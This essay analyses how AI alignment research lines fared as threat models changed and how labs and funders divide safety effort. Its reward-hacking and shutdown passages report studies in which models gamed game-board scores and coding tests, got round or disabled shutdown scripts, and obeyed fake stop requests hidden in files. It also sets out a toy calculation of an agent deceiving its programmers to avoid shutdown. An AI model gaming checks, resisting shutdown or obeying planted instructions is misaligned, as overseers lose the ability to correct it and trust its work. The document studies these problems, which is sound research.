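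Specialised research may also fail where broad research fails. The theory of stable goals scored 5 against a sharp left turn in the invented table, but that score assumes researchers succeed in developing it. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get shut down. Soares guessed in 2022 that theoretical work of this kind, at the pace of the previous decade, would take about a century to produce an understanding good enough to align a system.

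If the theory has a 5% chance of arriving in time, its expected payoff under a sharp left turn is 0.25 points. A broad tool certain to remove 0.25 points would do as well. If broad tools would remove nothing, as in the objection, even a 5% chance is better, but the margin is small and both numbers are guesses.

Soares thinks the remedy is more attempts. He counted between three and six people working on this kind of theory and suggested that if there were fifty, one might get lucky. He doubted Wentworth's programme on abstraction too, but said that if he felt the same way about a hundred fairly uncorrelated programmes, he would start to think the odds were favourable. If a hundred independent programmes each had a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be about 87%.

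Correlation between programmes matters as much here as it does between safeguards. Suppose instead that all hundred programmes assume that goals and concepts have precise definitions. If this assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each programme has a 10% chance of success if it is, each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that any of them succeeds is now only about 20%. Theorists who know one another and read the same essays could easily share an assumption like this without noticing.

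They would also have trouble knowing whether they were making progress. Yudkowsky says the field has no reliable way to recognise progress, so a billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He means AI safety research in general, but the problem is worst for theory about systems that don't exist yet, whereas researchers can at least see when a probe fails on today's models.

Broad research could help with this. Interpretability might let theorists check whether trained networks form the concepts a theory predicts, which is how Wentworth hopes to use it. A theory could pass this check on current networks and still fail after a sharp left turn, but the check would expose some wrong theories early. If better tools raised a theory's chance of success from 5% to 7.5%, they would add about 0.13 points to its expected payoff of 0.25 under a sharp left turn. They would add nothing if nobody was working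 on the theory, so in the hardest case this kind of broad research is valuable only if somebody also funds the specialised work.

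## Research lines that outlived the threat models behind them

Nobody can yet test how today's research would do against a superintelligence, but alignment researchers have changed their minds about the main danger before. Some research begun under earlier threat models is now about ten years old, so we can ask how much of it was still useful after the change. This is a fitting check on Wentworth's case for robust bottlenecks, because in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* he says he wants a target that will still look good in hindsight after a surprise has wrecked his plan.

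This section counts a research line as having kept its value if developers still use it to train or test current models, or if it still produces results that researchers cite when they discuss present threats. A line doesn't qualify just because its founding paper is still cited, since people often cite papers without taking up their methods or questions.

### How the main worry changed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the worry behind MIRI's work at the time. An AI can meet nearly any goal better with more resources, so a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would, by default, have reason to take resources from people, deceive its operators and resist attempts to debug it.

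The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Bostrom's argument depends on a sudden jump in one system's abilities, which lets that system overpower everyone else and leaves its developers no chance to learn by trial and error. Such arguments had influenced the use of millions of dollars and many people's careers, according to an introduction to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel thought they had received too little scrutiny given that influence.

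In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) kept the concern about badly specified goals but dropped the focus on superintelligence, which they thought led to needless speculation. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has one thing in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They chose five problems that people could start experimenting on at once: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and coping with situations unlike those in training.

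Adamczewski found that by 2019 several prominent arguments no longer depended on a sudden jump. Christiano and Katja Grace described human values slowly losing influence to AI systems across the economy. Other people worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition wearing away what people value. One commenter doubted that anyone had changed their mind, and argued that plenty of people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and the community had just grown to include them.

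Language models made the 2014 picture look dated, because a system that predicts text isn't obviously maximising anything in the world. But the picture has partly returned. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes some models released in late 2024 as the last generation before a new kind of training became standard, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Companies now train agents this way and let them act on computers for hours. So only some research lines outlived their threat model, because for others it came back.

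### Badly specified rewards

Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so disables its own vision.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues turned this and related problems into the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small game boards. On some of them the agent sees one score, while a hidden score measures what the researchers actually want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested recent language models on text versions of the boards without telling them the aim. One board is a boat race, where the agent should complete laps but earns points by stepping on arrow tiles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two cells to collect points, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Its average hidden score was 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking,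 which completed the laps.

Some of these failures may have happened because the models weren't told what the researchers wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the better model scored with no instructions. When they trained smaller open models on the visible score, that score rose while the hidden one stayed flat or fell.

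The problem also appears in training that is closer to what companies do. In the coding experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model cheated in 49.8% of its answers after ordinary reinforcement learning, by defining a test function that always passed and submitting a wrong solution. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the training step at which a model will cheat in half of its answers. The model's cheating rate before training is a poor guide, because changing the learning rate or the task order can alter the result a lot. A developer could use a good prediction to fix a training run before paying for it.

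Research on reward hacking has kept its value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as a systemic risk that was long regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

### Two ways to learn a goal from people

If designers can't write a goal down correctly, a machine could learn it from people instead. Two proposals for this appeared about a year apart and have fared very differently.

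Christiano and colleagues published theirs as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward R. As *B-Pref* (2021) sets it out, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

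If the reward model gives clip A a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, it predicts that the person will pick A about 73% of the time. When she picks B, training raises B's reward relative to A's. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's scores and produces new clips to compare. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs $36 at the US minimum wage.

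People can compare two answers to a question as easily as two clips, so the method carried over to language models, and companies now also use AI systems to make the comparisons. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the method had made several of its later techniques possible, including training a model on feedback guided by written principles. Researchers still disagree about whether the method did more to improve safety or to speed up AI progress, but it meets the criterion more clearly than any other line of research here.

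The other proposal was *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It describes a game between a person, who knows the goal, and a robot that doesn't but gets the same payoff as she does. The main result, as summarised in the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that the pair do worse than they could if the person simply does the task as well as she can while the robot watches. In the best solution, she may teach on purpose, for instance by making coffee slowly and opening the cupboard where the cups are, and the robot takes her behaviour as teaching.

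Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an appealing account of how people and machines should cooperate, but it is very hard to compute. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explain that the earlier method has to consider every combination of actions the person might take under her possible goals, so the number of options grows exponentially with the number of goals. With four possible actions and ten possible goals, that makes 4¹⁰ combinations, or more than a million, at every step. Their method removed the exponential factor, which allowed larger problems, but nothing close to the range of things a person might want from a chatbot.

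There is little sign that companies train language models this way, but a method's decline is harder to document than its use, because researchers rarely publish papers about methods they didn't try. Part of the idea may have survived in preference learning. Christiano and colleagues cite the 2016 paper, and both methods start with a person who knows the goal and a machine that has to find it out. Preference learning leaves out the part where the machine stays unsure of the goal and keeps asking.

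### Supervision and impact penalties

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it for judgements that are impractical to make often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside mobile phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object it finds, even though the owner could easily answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the term for getting weaker but trustworthy people or models to supervise stronger ones, where the supervisor may not know the answer.

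The methods changed along with the problem. In 2018 researchers proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge, and breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Later, researchers trained strong models on the judgements of weak ones, as Wen and colleagues' agents did in 2026. This line of research has kept its value, although almost all that remains of the 2016 version is the difficulty of checking everything.

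Impact penalties come from the same 2016 paper. An agent told to move a box may knock over a vase in its path, and nobody can list every such side effect beforehand. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general, then showed why the obvious versions fail. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would try to stop people from changing things. Another version would limit an agent's influence, measured by the number of distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. A button that cuts power to a million homes would then count as only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not.

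Better impact measures followed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would otherwise have been, but does not claim to solve the whole problem. Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that greatly changes how well it could pursue them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) and *Low impact agency* (2023) review these measures and their remaining difficulties.

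Overman and Bayati have found a new use for the 2020 penalty. Several overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, each give a score qᵢ to every action an agent proposes and to a cautious default a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action a is

Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|,

and the system carries out the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own rating. Suppose a coding agent rates a change to some software at 10 and doing nothing at 1, and the change has a penalty of 3. With λ at 2 the change scores 4 and goes ahead. With λ at 4 it scores −2, so the system does nothing. The system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, until bad outcomes happen about as often as the user has said she will tolerate.

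In a test on software tasks, weak overseers held back a stronger agent that was working against them. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it doesn't protect against a first failure that nobody can undo, the case that worried people in 2014. One new use doesn't make impact penalties a current line of work, since they have mostly declined as a way to write safe goals.

### Shutdown and planted instructions

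*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines how to build an agent that lets people correct it. Such an agent would at least tolerate being altered or switched off, wouldn't manipulate its programmers, would repair its safety measures or report that they had broken, and would build only successors that behaved the same way. The paper studies a simplified case, an agent with a shutdown button.

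It is difficult to decide how much the agent should value being shut down. Suppose it expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It can cut that chance to 10% by deceiving its programmers, but would then earn 1 point less on the task. If shutting down is worth 0 points, honesty is worth 5 on average and deception 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent deceives. If shutting down is worth 20, honesty is worth 15, but the agent can do better by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. If that also loses it 1 point on the task and raises the chance of shutdown to 90%, it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. When shutting down is worth exactly 10, neither trick raises the agent's expected score.

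An agent whose incentives are balanced in this way is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They stressed that the button was a toy model for thinking about correction and that they didn't expect to attach one to a real agent.

Researchers now run shutdown tests on real agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and interrupted them with a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling them to allow it cut this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Thorstad doesn't think the experiment shows that a dangerous system would be hard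 to shut down, since the task was harmless, most of the shutdown avoidance came from one model, and clearer instructions stopped the resistance in Google DeepMind's tests.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) addresses some of these objections by inserting stop requests into recordings of many kinds of coding work. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm that a request comes from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests on seven models, agents failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on terminal tasks. In real developers' recorded sessions, about 61% of failures came after the agent had verified the signature. Moonshot's Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

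Kimi's reply resembles the 2015 theory, in which an agent resists being stopped because it would lose something. Many other failures don't resemble it. On terminal tasks, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious, and on one benchmark the models gave no reason in about half of the failures. Biyani and colleagues warn that stated reasons don't establish a model's motives. The low rates aren't strong evidence against the theory either, since Soares and colleagues thought that weak agents would be easy to switch off and that trouble would begin once an agent could think of disabling the button.

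Corrigibility therefore passes the test as a research question. Biyani and colleagues cite the 2015 paper, and one of them, Elliott Thornley, has proved theorems about when agents resist shutdown. Theorists such as Nayebi (2026) still work from the 2015 requirements. But there is little sign that developers use the formal work when they train models.

The same study also bears on adversarial robustness, which concerns how a system handles input designed to mislead it. The field became known for work on images, where researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Jailbreaks raise the same concern with text, and they were among the failures Chen and colleagues' agents worked on. Files can also mislead agents that read them. In tests without the signature system, Biyani's group hid a fake stop request in spreadsheets, code and database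 results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 26 of 32 fake requests and xAI's Grok 4.6 followed 15, while Anthropic's Fable 5 followed one and Qwen followed none.

Qwen's perfect record is less impressive because, without signatures, it also ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on the same tasks, while Gemini ignored only 4%. A developer who trains agents to resist planted instructions may make them worse at obeying real ones, so robustness research and shutdown research depend on each other. The concern behind the image research still applies, but the attack here was an ordinary English sentence, and writing it did not require the mathematics of altered images.

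### Logical uncertainty

Someone can be uncertain whether a particular 300-digit number is prime even though the answer follows from facts she already knows, because she hasn't had time to work it out. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what she knows, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for reasoners who don't.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders can bet on mathematical statements. Prices are good if no trader who computes reasonably quickly and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them. The paper presents an algorithm that meets this condition and shows that it assigns sensible probabilities to claims nobody has proved yet, including claims about its own future beliefs.

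Others have built on the result, including *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls it the "crown jewel" of its literature and uses it to think about prediction markets for claims that nobody can ever settle. But that is work in logic. There is little sign that anyone uses logical induction to train or test language models, or cites it in connection with a present threat, so by the criterion this line of research didn't keep its value.

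### What the survivors have in common

Separating each problem from its early method makes the record clearer.

| Research line | Does the problem matter for current models? | What happened to the early method |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified rewards | Yes | The 2017 game boards now test language models |
| Learning from preferences | Yes | In wide use, with AI judges added |
| Supervising abler systems | Yes, in a harder form | Replaced several times |
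| Adversarial inputs | Yes | Attacks can now be plain text |
| Corrigibility | Yes | Little used outside theory |
| Impact penalties | Probably | One penalty reused for oversight |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Yes | Little sign of use |
| Logical uncertainty | Little sign so far | Used in logic and prediction-market theory |

Seven of the eight research lines survived if a line only needs its problem to still matter, but perhaps only two did if its original method must still be in regular use on current models. Renaming makes survival harder to judge, since a generous reader can find cooperative inverse reinforcement learning inside preference learning, while a strict one can say that scalable oversight died and its name was reused for other work. The safer lesson for a newcomer is to choose a problem she expects to last and be ready to change methods.

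Early claims of breadth were a poor guide to which research lines would last. Soares and Fallenstein made the broadest claim, describing their topics, including logical uncertainty, as problems for "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. Logical uncertainty did worst of these lines. Preference learning did better, though it began with the modest purpose of training agents on tasks where nobody could write down the reward.

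Testing on real systems better explains which research lines lasted. MIRI said in its research guide that its work looked more like pure mathematics than practical machine learning, and little of that work has been applied to current models. Oversight researchers kept trying their methods on whatever models existed, so they noticed when the models changed. Such testing isn't sufficient, however. Reward hacking and impact penalties appeared in the same 2016 paper and were tested in similar experiments on small game boards, but only reward hacking became a large field.

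Some of the difference was luck. Nobody in 2016 could have known that training on checkable rewards would become standard after 2024. If companies had stuck to predicting text, reward hacking might still look like a curiosity. In 2016 MIRI added a machine learning agenda, which might have brought its theorists closer to real systems. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled the agenda when the two researchers behind it left.

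These judgements also depend on when they are made. A reviewer in 2020 would have had less reason to rate reward hacking highly, and a reviewer in 2035 may think better of impact penalties if agents start doing more damage in the physical world. Ten years may be too short to judge theory. Soares and Fallenstein recall that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, and that Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how one could in principle. Judging research by what companies use today also favours whatever helps them sell products. The table leaves out lines that vanished completely, because people only think to check the ones they remember.

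Even a research line that clearly survived may not be decisive. Preference learning became standard despite known faults, such as teaching models to flatter people. Survival shows that a problem kept some value when the threat models changed, but not that its value was ever large. The threat models also changed only within limits. All eight lines grew out of fears about what a system might do against its designers' wishes, so their survival is little evidence that they help with gradual harm from many obedient systems.

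A problem can also last because nobody has solved it. Researchers are still publishing on reward hacking ten years after naming it, partly because every fix so far has been incomplete. Garrabrant and colleagues arguably answered most of their question, and research that has answered its question leads to few later papers for a test like this one to count.

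## How laboratories and funders spread their bets

Organisations have to divide their people and money among research lines now, before they can see which will last, and several have published their reasons.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic described a "portfolio approach" to safety. It had found even near-term systems hard to predict, so it planned for three scenarios that differ in how hard alignment turns out to be.

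In the optimistic scenario, methods that developers already had in 2023 are largely enough for alignment. These include constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model on feedback guided by written principles, and training on human ratings. The main remaining dangers are deliberate misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic thought its safety research would matter less in this case, and said it might turn to helping policymakers.

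In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but enough scientific work can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful models and share those methods with other developers. If alignment proved only moderately hard, Anthropic expected to make substantial progress by refining constitutional AI. If alignment proved harder, interpretability seemed the most promising approach.

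In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent disaster and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop development.

It aimed to develop better safety techniques and better ways to tell how safe a system is, and claimed that both would be useful in every scenario.

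| Scenario | Better techniques | Better detection of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Shows that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | May be what prevents catastrophe | Checks that the remaining risk is low |
| Pessimistic | Their failure suggests the problem is insoluble | Convinces other people of this |

The weakest entry is the one for techniques in the pessimistic scenario, because a failed technique teaches people something only if they notice the failure. That may be hard if this scenario looks like the optimistic one at first.

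The portfolio is also narrower than it looks, because the scenarios are levels of difficulty rather than threat models. They mostly describe how hard it is to prevent one danger, a system that its developers can't align. Misuse and economic upheaval appear mainly as problems that remain if alignment is easy.

Anthropic also hedged unevenly across the scenarios, aiming most of all to improve the outcome in the intermediate one, where it thought research was most likely to matter.

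### Scaling up in the wrong scenario

A reader of Anthropic's post on an online forum asked how likely the company thought each scenario was. Olah replied that it had no official figures, but that staff estimates averaged out to close to equal probabilities. He called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying". But he wrote that Anthropic's research was in some ways more invested in the optimistic scenarios at that point, because progress there was easier. His example was work that might raise the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%.

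Olah also argued that simple techniques help researchers prepare for harder scenarios. In many pessimistic scenarios, a simple technique seems to work and then fails subtly, and researchers can't study that failure without first having the technique.

A commenter objected that the best actions for the optimistic scenario can be harmful in the pessimistic one. Anthropic trains leading models partly because some dangers may appear only in large ones. This does little harm if models end up aligned almost by default, but every larger model is a risk if alignment is nearly impossible and dangerous abilities arrive abruptly. As an example, the commenter cited three-digit addition, where slightly larger models went from almost 0% accuracy to 80%. The commenter would have stopped scaling and tried to work out how much of GPT-4's ability anyone could have predicted from GPT-3.

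The same commenter objected that equal probabilities would let Anthropic answer any argument against scaling by pointing to a different scenario.

Suppose training a larger model for safety research raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points in the intermediate scenario, doesn't change it in the optimistic one, and lowers it by c points in the pessimistic one. If each scenario has a probability of one third, training the model is worthwhile if c is below 10. For someone who puts 70% on the pessimistic scenario and 20% on the intermediate one, c must be below about 2.9. Anthropic can divide its researchers between the scenarios, but it must either train the model or not, and that decision also affects people outside the company.

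Another commenter added that developers who overestimate the benefit of scaling are the most likely to go ahead. If ten companies make honest but noisy estimates, and the true value of scaling is slightly negative, the most optimistic company may well scale anyway.

In a partial answer, Anthropic staff said they expected some continuity in how abilities grow, because even changes that looked abrupt usually took place over a tenfold increase in computing power, though they wouldn't rule out extremely abrupt ones. If they were right, a company that scales in small steps should get some warning. They didn't address the worry that OpenAI and Anthropic, two safety-minded companies, were speeding each other up. A commenter who returned to the discussion in 2026 called the proposed study a sad missed opportunity, since the next gains in ability would be much vaguer than learning to multiply and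 so harder to trace.

Publishing safety research can also help people build stronger models. A commenter noted that a Stanford laboratory had credited interpretability research, including Anthropic's, with inspiring a new model design that takes less computing power to train. Interpretability research, which Olah is betting on for the pessimistic scenario, could therefore speed up AI in all three scenarios. Anthropic replied that it treats no area as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release separately.

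### What Anthropic did afterwards

In 2023, Anthropic listed six research directions: interpretability, scalable oversight, learning from processes instead of outcomes, generalisation, testing for dangerous failures, and effects on society. Its later work follows much of this list. Anthropic wanted to use interpretability to find out whether a model was "playing along" with tests, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this to a limited extent. The reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues combined generalisation with deliberately induced failures, and the automated research by Wen, Qiu and colleagues was about scalable oversight.

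Process-oriented learning is the clearest departure. The idea was to reward a model for following steps that experts understand and approve, whether or not it gets the right answer, so that it isn't rewarded for succeeding in ways no one can follow. In 2023 Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. But the training that MacDiarmid's group studied in 2025 rewarded models when their code passed its tests, which is the kind of outcome-based learning that the idea was meant to replace. Checkable rewards produce capable coding agents, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use them.

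Anthropic has also weakened its plan for the pessimistic scenario. In 2023 it wrote that it should always act as though it might be in that scenario unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. That became harder in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause if safeguards were inadequate. It can still warn others of the danger, but it has given up some of its commitment to act on its own.

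Publications are an imperfect guide to how a company divides its effort, because failed projects often produce no paper. Anthropic's 2023 post doesn't include the number of people who worked on each direction.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan (Shah et al.) groups risks by which responses would work against them. It separates misuse from misalignment because the adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Some methods apply to both. For example, access controls can keep unauthorised users away from a model's dangerous abilities, and they can also limit what the model itself can reach if the company treats it as an untrusted insider.

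The plan leaves out structural risks, which would include the economic drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Shah's group says these risks often need separate remedies, including new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. It expects some technical work to help indirectly. For example, if developers learn to train a model towards any target they choose, regulators can write rules about the target.

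Shah and colleagues also focus on measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods, because they worry that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees won't be ready in time. They plan for systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Google DeepMind divides its technical work between two threat models, misuse and misalignment. Because it assumes gradual progress, it puts little work into the possibility of a sharp left turn.

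Even when a laboratory works on both misalignment and misuse, its work on one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many alignment techniques make misuse more dangerous, and they recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance to limit that harm. Google DeepMind's plan, written by Shah and colleagues, includes the technical measures but leaves governance to others, although they describe technical solutions as only half of the picture.

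In February 2026, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a British alignment fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, on the need for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Krakovna similarly argues that different teams should cover different assumptions.

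OpenAI has worked on more than one danger. Its confessions research concerns models that misreport their work, and its limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber tools concern misuse. OpenAI adopted those limits after finding that a particular model was dangerous, so they are better evidence of how it responds to a threat than of how it divides research between threats.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has more money to distribute than anyone else in the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures.

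| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to all causes in 2025 came to just over $1 billion, so AI safety may receive about as much in 2026 as all causes did in 2025.

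Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* explains why the funder splits its resources among four broad outlooks: improving health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up scientific progress, and extending moral concern to animals. The main argument is that people who rank these differently may disagree about values, and there may be no neutral scale for comparing, say, a chicken's suffering with a child's life. The best opportunities under each outlook also eventually run out, and working in several areas makes it easier for the funder to move money if its views change.

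The argument about values doesn't carry over to AI threat models, because people who hold different threat models disagree about facts. Someone who fears a plague and someone who fears a scheming model both want to prevent catastrophe, and they can compare their work by how much it lowers the chance of one. The arguments from diminishing returns and from keeping options open do apply, but they are the usual reasons to diversify. Coefficient Giving doesn't claim otherwise, since it uses worldview diversification to divide money between causes.

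Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, from attacking a model's safeguards to studying how it might hide its reasoning. The methods vary a lot, but both scenarios that motivated the call concern misalignment. In one, AI agents about as capable as people develop goals that conflict with their developers'. In the other, techniques that worked on such agents fail on a superintelligence.

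Even jailbreaks, which people usually discuss as a misuse problem, appear there mainly as inputs that might accidentally trigger bad behaviour. The area closest to misuse is unlearning, which means removing a model's knowledge of subjects such as virology.

The call marked eight areas as favourites and set a higher bar for three: more transparent model designs, clearer thinking about the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A funder who doubted her own threat model might want more clear thinking about risks, and one worried about a sharp left turn might want more of the new approaches. But the higher bar may only mean that Open Philanthropy expected few good proposals in those areas. One of the favourites, estimating the chance of bad behaviour too rare to appear in testing, was also meant to help with very capable systems.

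Coefficient Giving mostly covers misuse through other teams. Its biosecurity team issued a separate funding call in 2026, and one reason Coefficient Giving gave was that AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. That team received less than a fifth as much money as the AI work in both 2024 and 2025. The biosecurity team also supports defences against engineered diseases, which would help however the diseases were designed. Coefficient Giving therefore spreads money across threat models by dividing them between teams.

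It also hedges on when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for it to arrive within a few years, and the other AI teams, organised by theme, spread their work across different possible dates.

### The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include governments, charities and AI companies. It opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by the first awards, in February 2026. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average award of about £450,000.

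The stated reason for the spread is that progress needs many disciplines. One project, led by economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour. Another, at Stanford, tests a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A third, at Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

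According to *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI's fund supports work against "risks from misaligned AI systems", either by stopping a system that attempts harm or by designing systems that don't attempt it. The document groups its research questions by academic discipline, so a mathematician and a psychologist can both win a grant, but someone who expects the harm to come from obedient systems has little reason to apply.

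A second public call was due in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely this year. AISI still expects to run other academic grants.

AISI as a whole covers more than alignment. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber and criminal misuse, autonomous systems, society's resilience and AI's influence on people's opinions among the institute's research areas. AISI also funds outside work on how AI affects infrastructure and institutions. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 such projects with up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, compared with £27 million for alignment. These grants come closer to addressing harm from many AI systems together than most technical alignment work does, though they concentrate on keeping services such as hospitals and financial markets running.

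The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, is much smaller and has a nearly opposite pattern. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a study of how far AI helps people attack industrial control systems, tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, an evaluation of agents' hacking abilities, and research on how groups of AI agents punish one another. These projects address dangers ranging from cyberattacks to interactions between agents, but they mostly rely on evaluation. Evaluations help only if somebody acts on them, so the projects offer less protection than their range of topics suggests.

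### Reasons and convenience

Organisations give reasonable arguments for spreading their bets, but their choices also tend to suit them. Laboratories' choices partly reflect what customers will buy. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its alignment techniques are often economically valuable, and companies can sell a model that follows instructions and refuses to help criminals. They have less to gain from studying economic drift, which their own sales might hasten. Ministers also have a commercial reason to support alignment research. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described lack of trust as one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said alignment research "tackles this head-on".

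But customer demand can't explain why Anthropic made what it called a big, risky bet on reverse engineering whole networks, or why charities that sell nothing also concentrate on misalignment.

UK AISI's alignment team has written that researchers struggle to identify the most critical problems, so they drift towards ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test and neglect others that matter to the whole system. The team proposes drafting a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and working on whichever parts lack support. UK AISI also said that it deliberately chose areas for the Alignment Project that the safety community underrates. It acknowledged, however, that many of the project's questions concerned scalable oversight and debate because its staff and collaborators had worked on those most, so the selection may also reflect its own preferences.

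Open Philanthropy also said that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew and weren't meant as a list of the most important problems. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says that staff time is the main thing holding it back, and that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute run by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. Quick decisions are valuable if time is short, but they probably favour people the grantmakers or their advisers already trust.

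Coefficient Giving's largest grants show how this can reduce the variety of the field. It has approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times what the 2025 call planned to spend on all 21 areas. Irving was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and he helped write the project's research agenda. Coefficient Giving is also giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. These may be excellent choices, but the public fund and the biggest private funder are less independent than their separate budgets suggest. If Irving's approach to alignment rests on a mistaken assumption, both could suffer.

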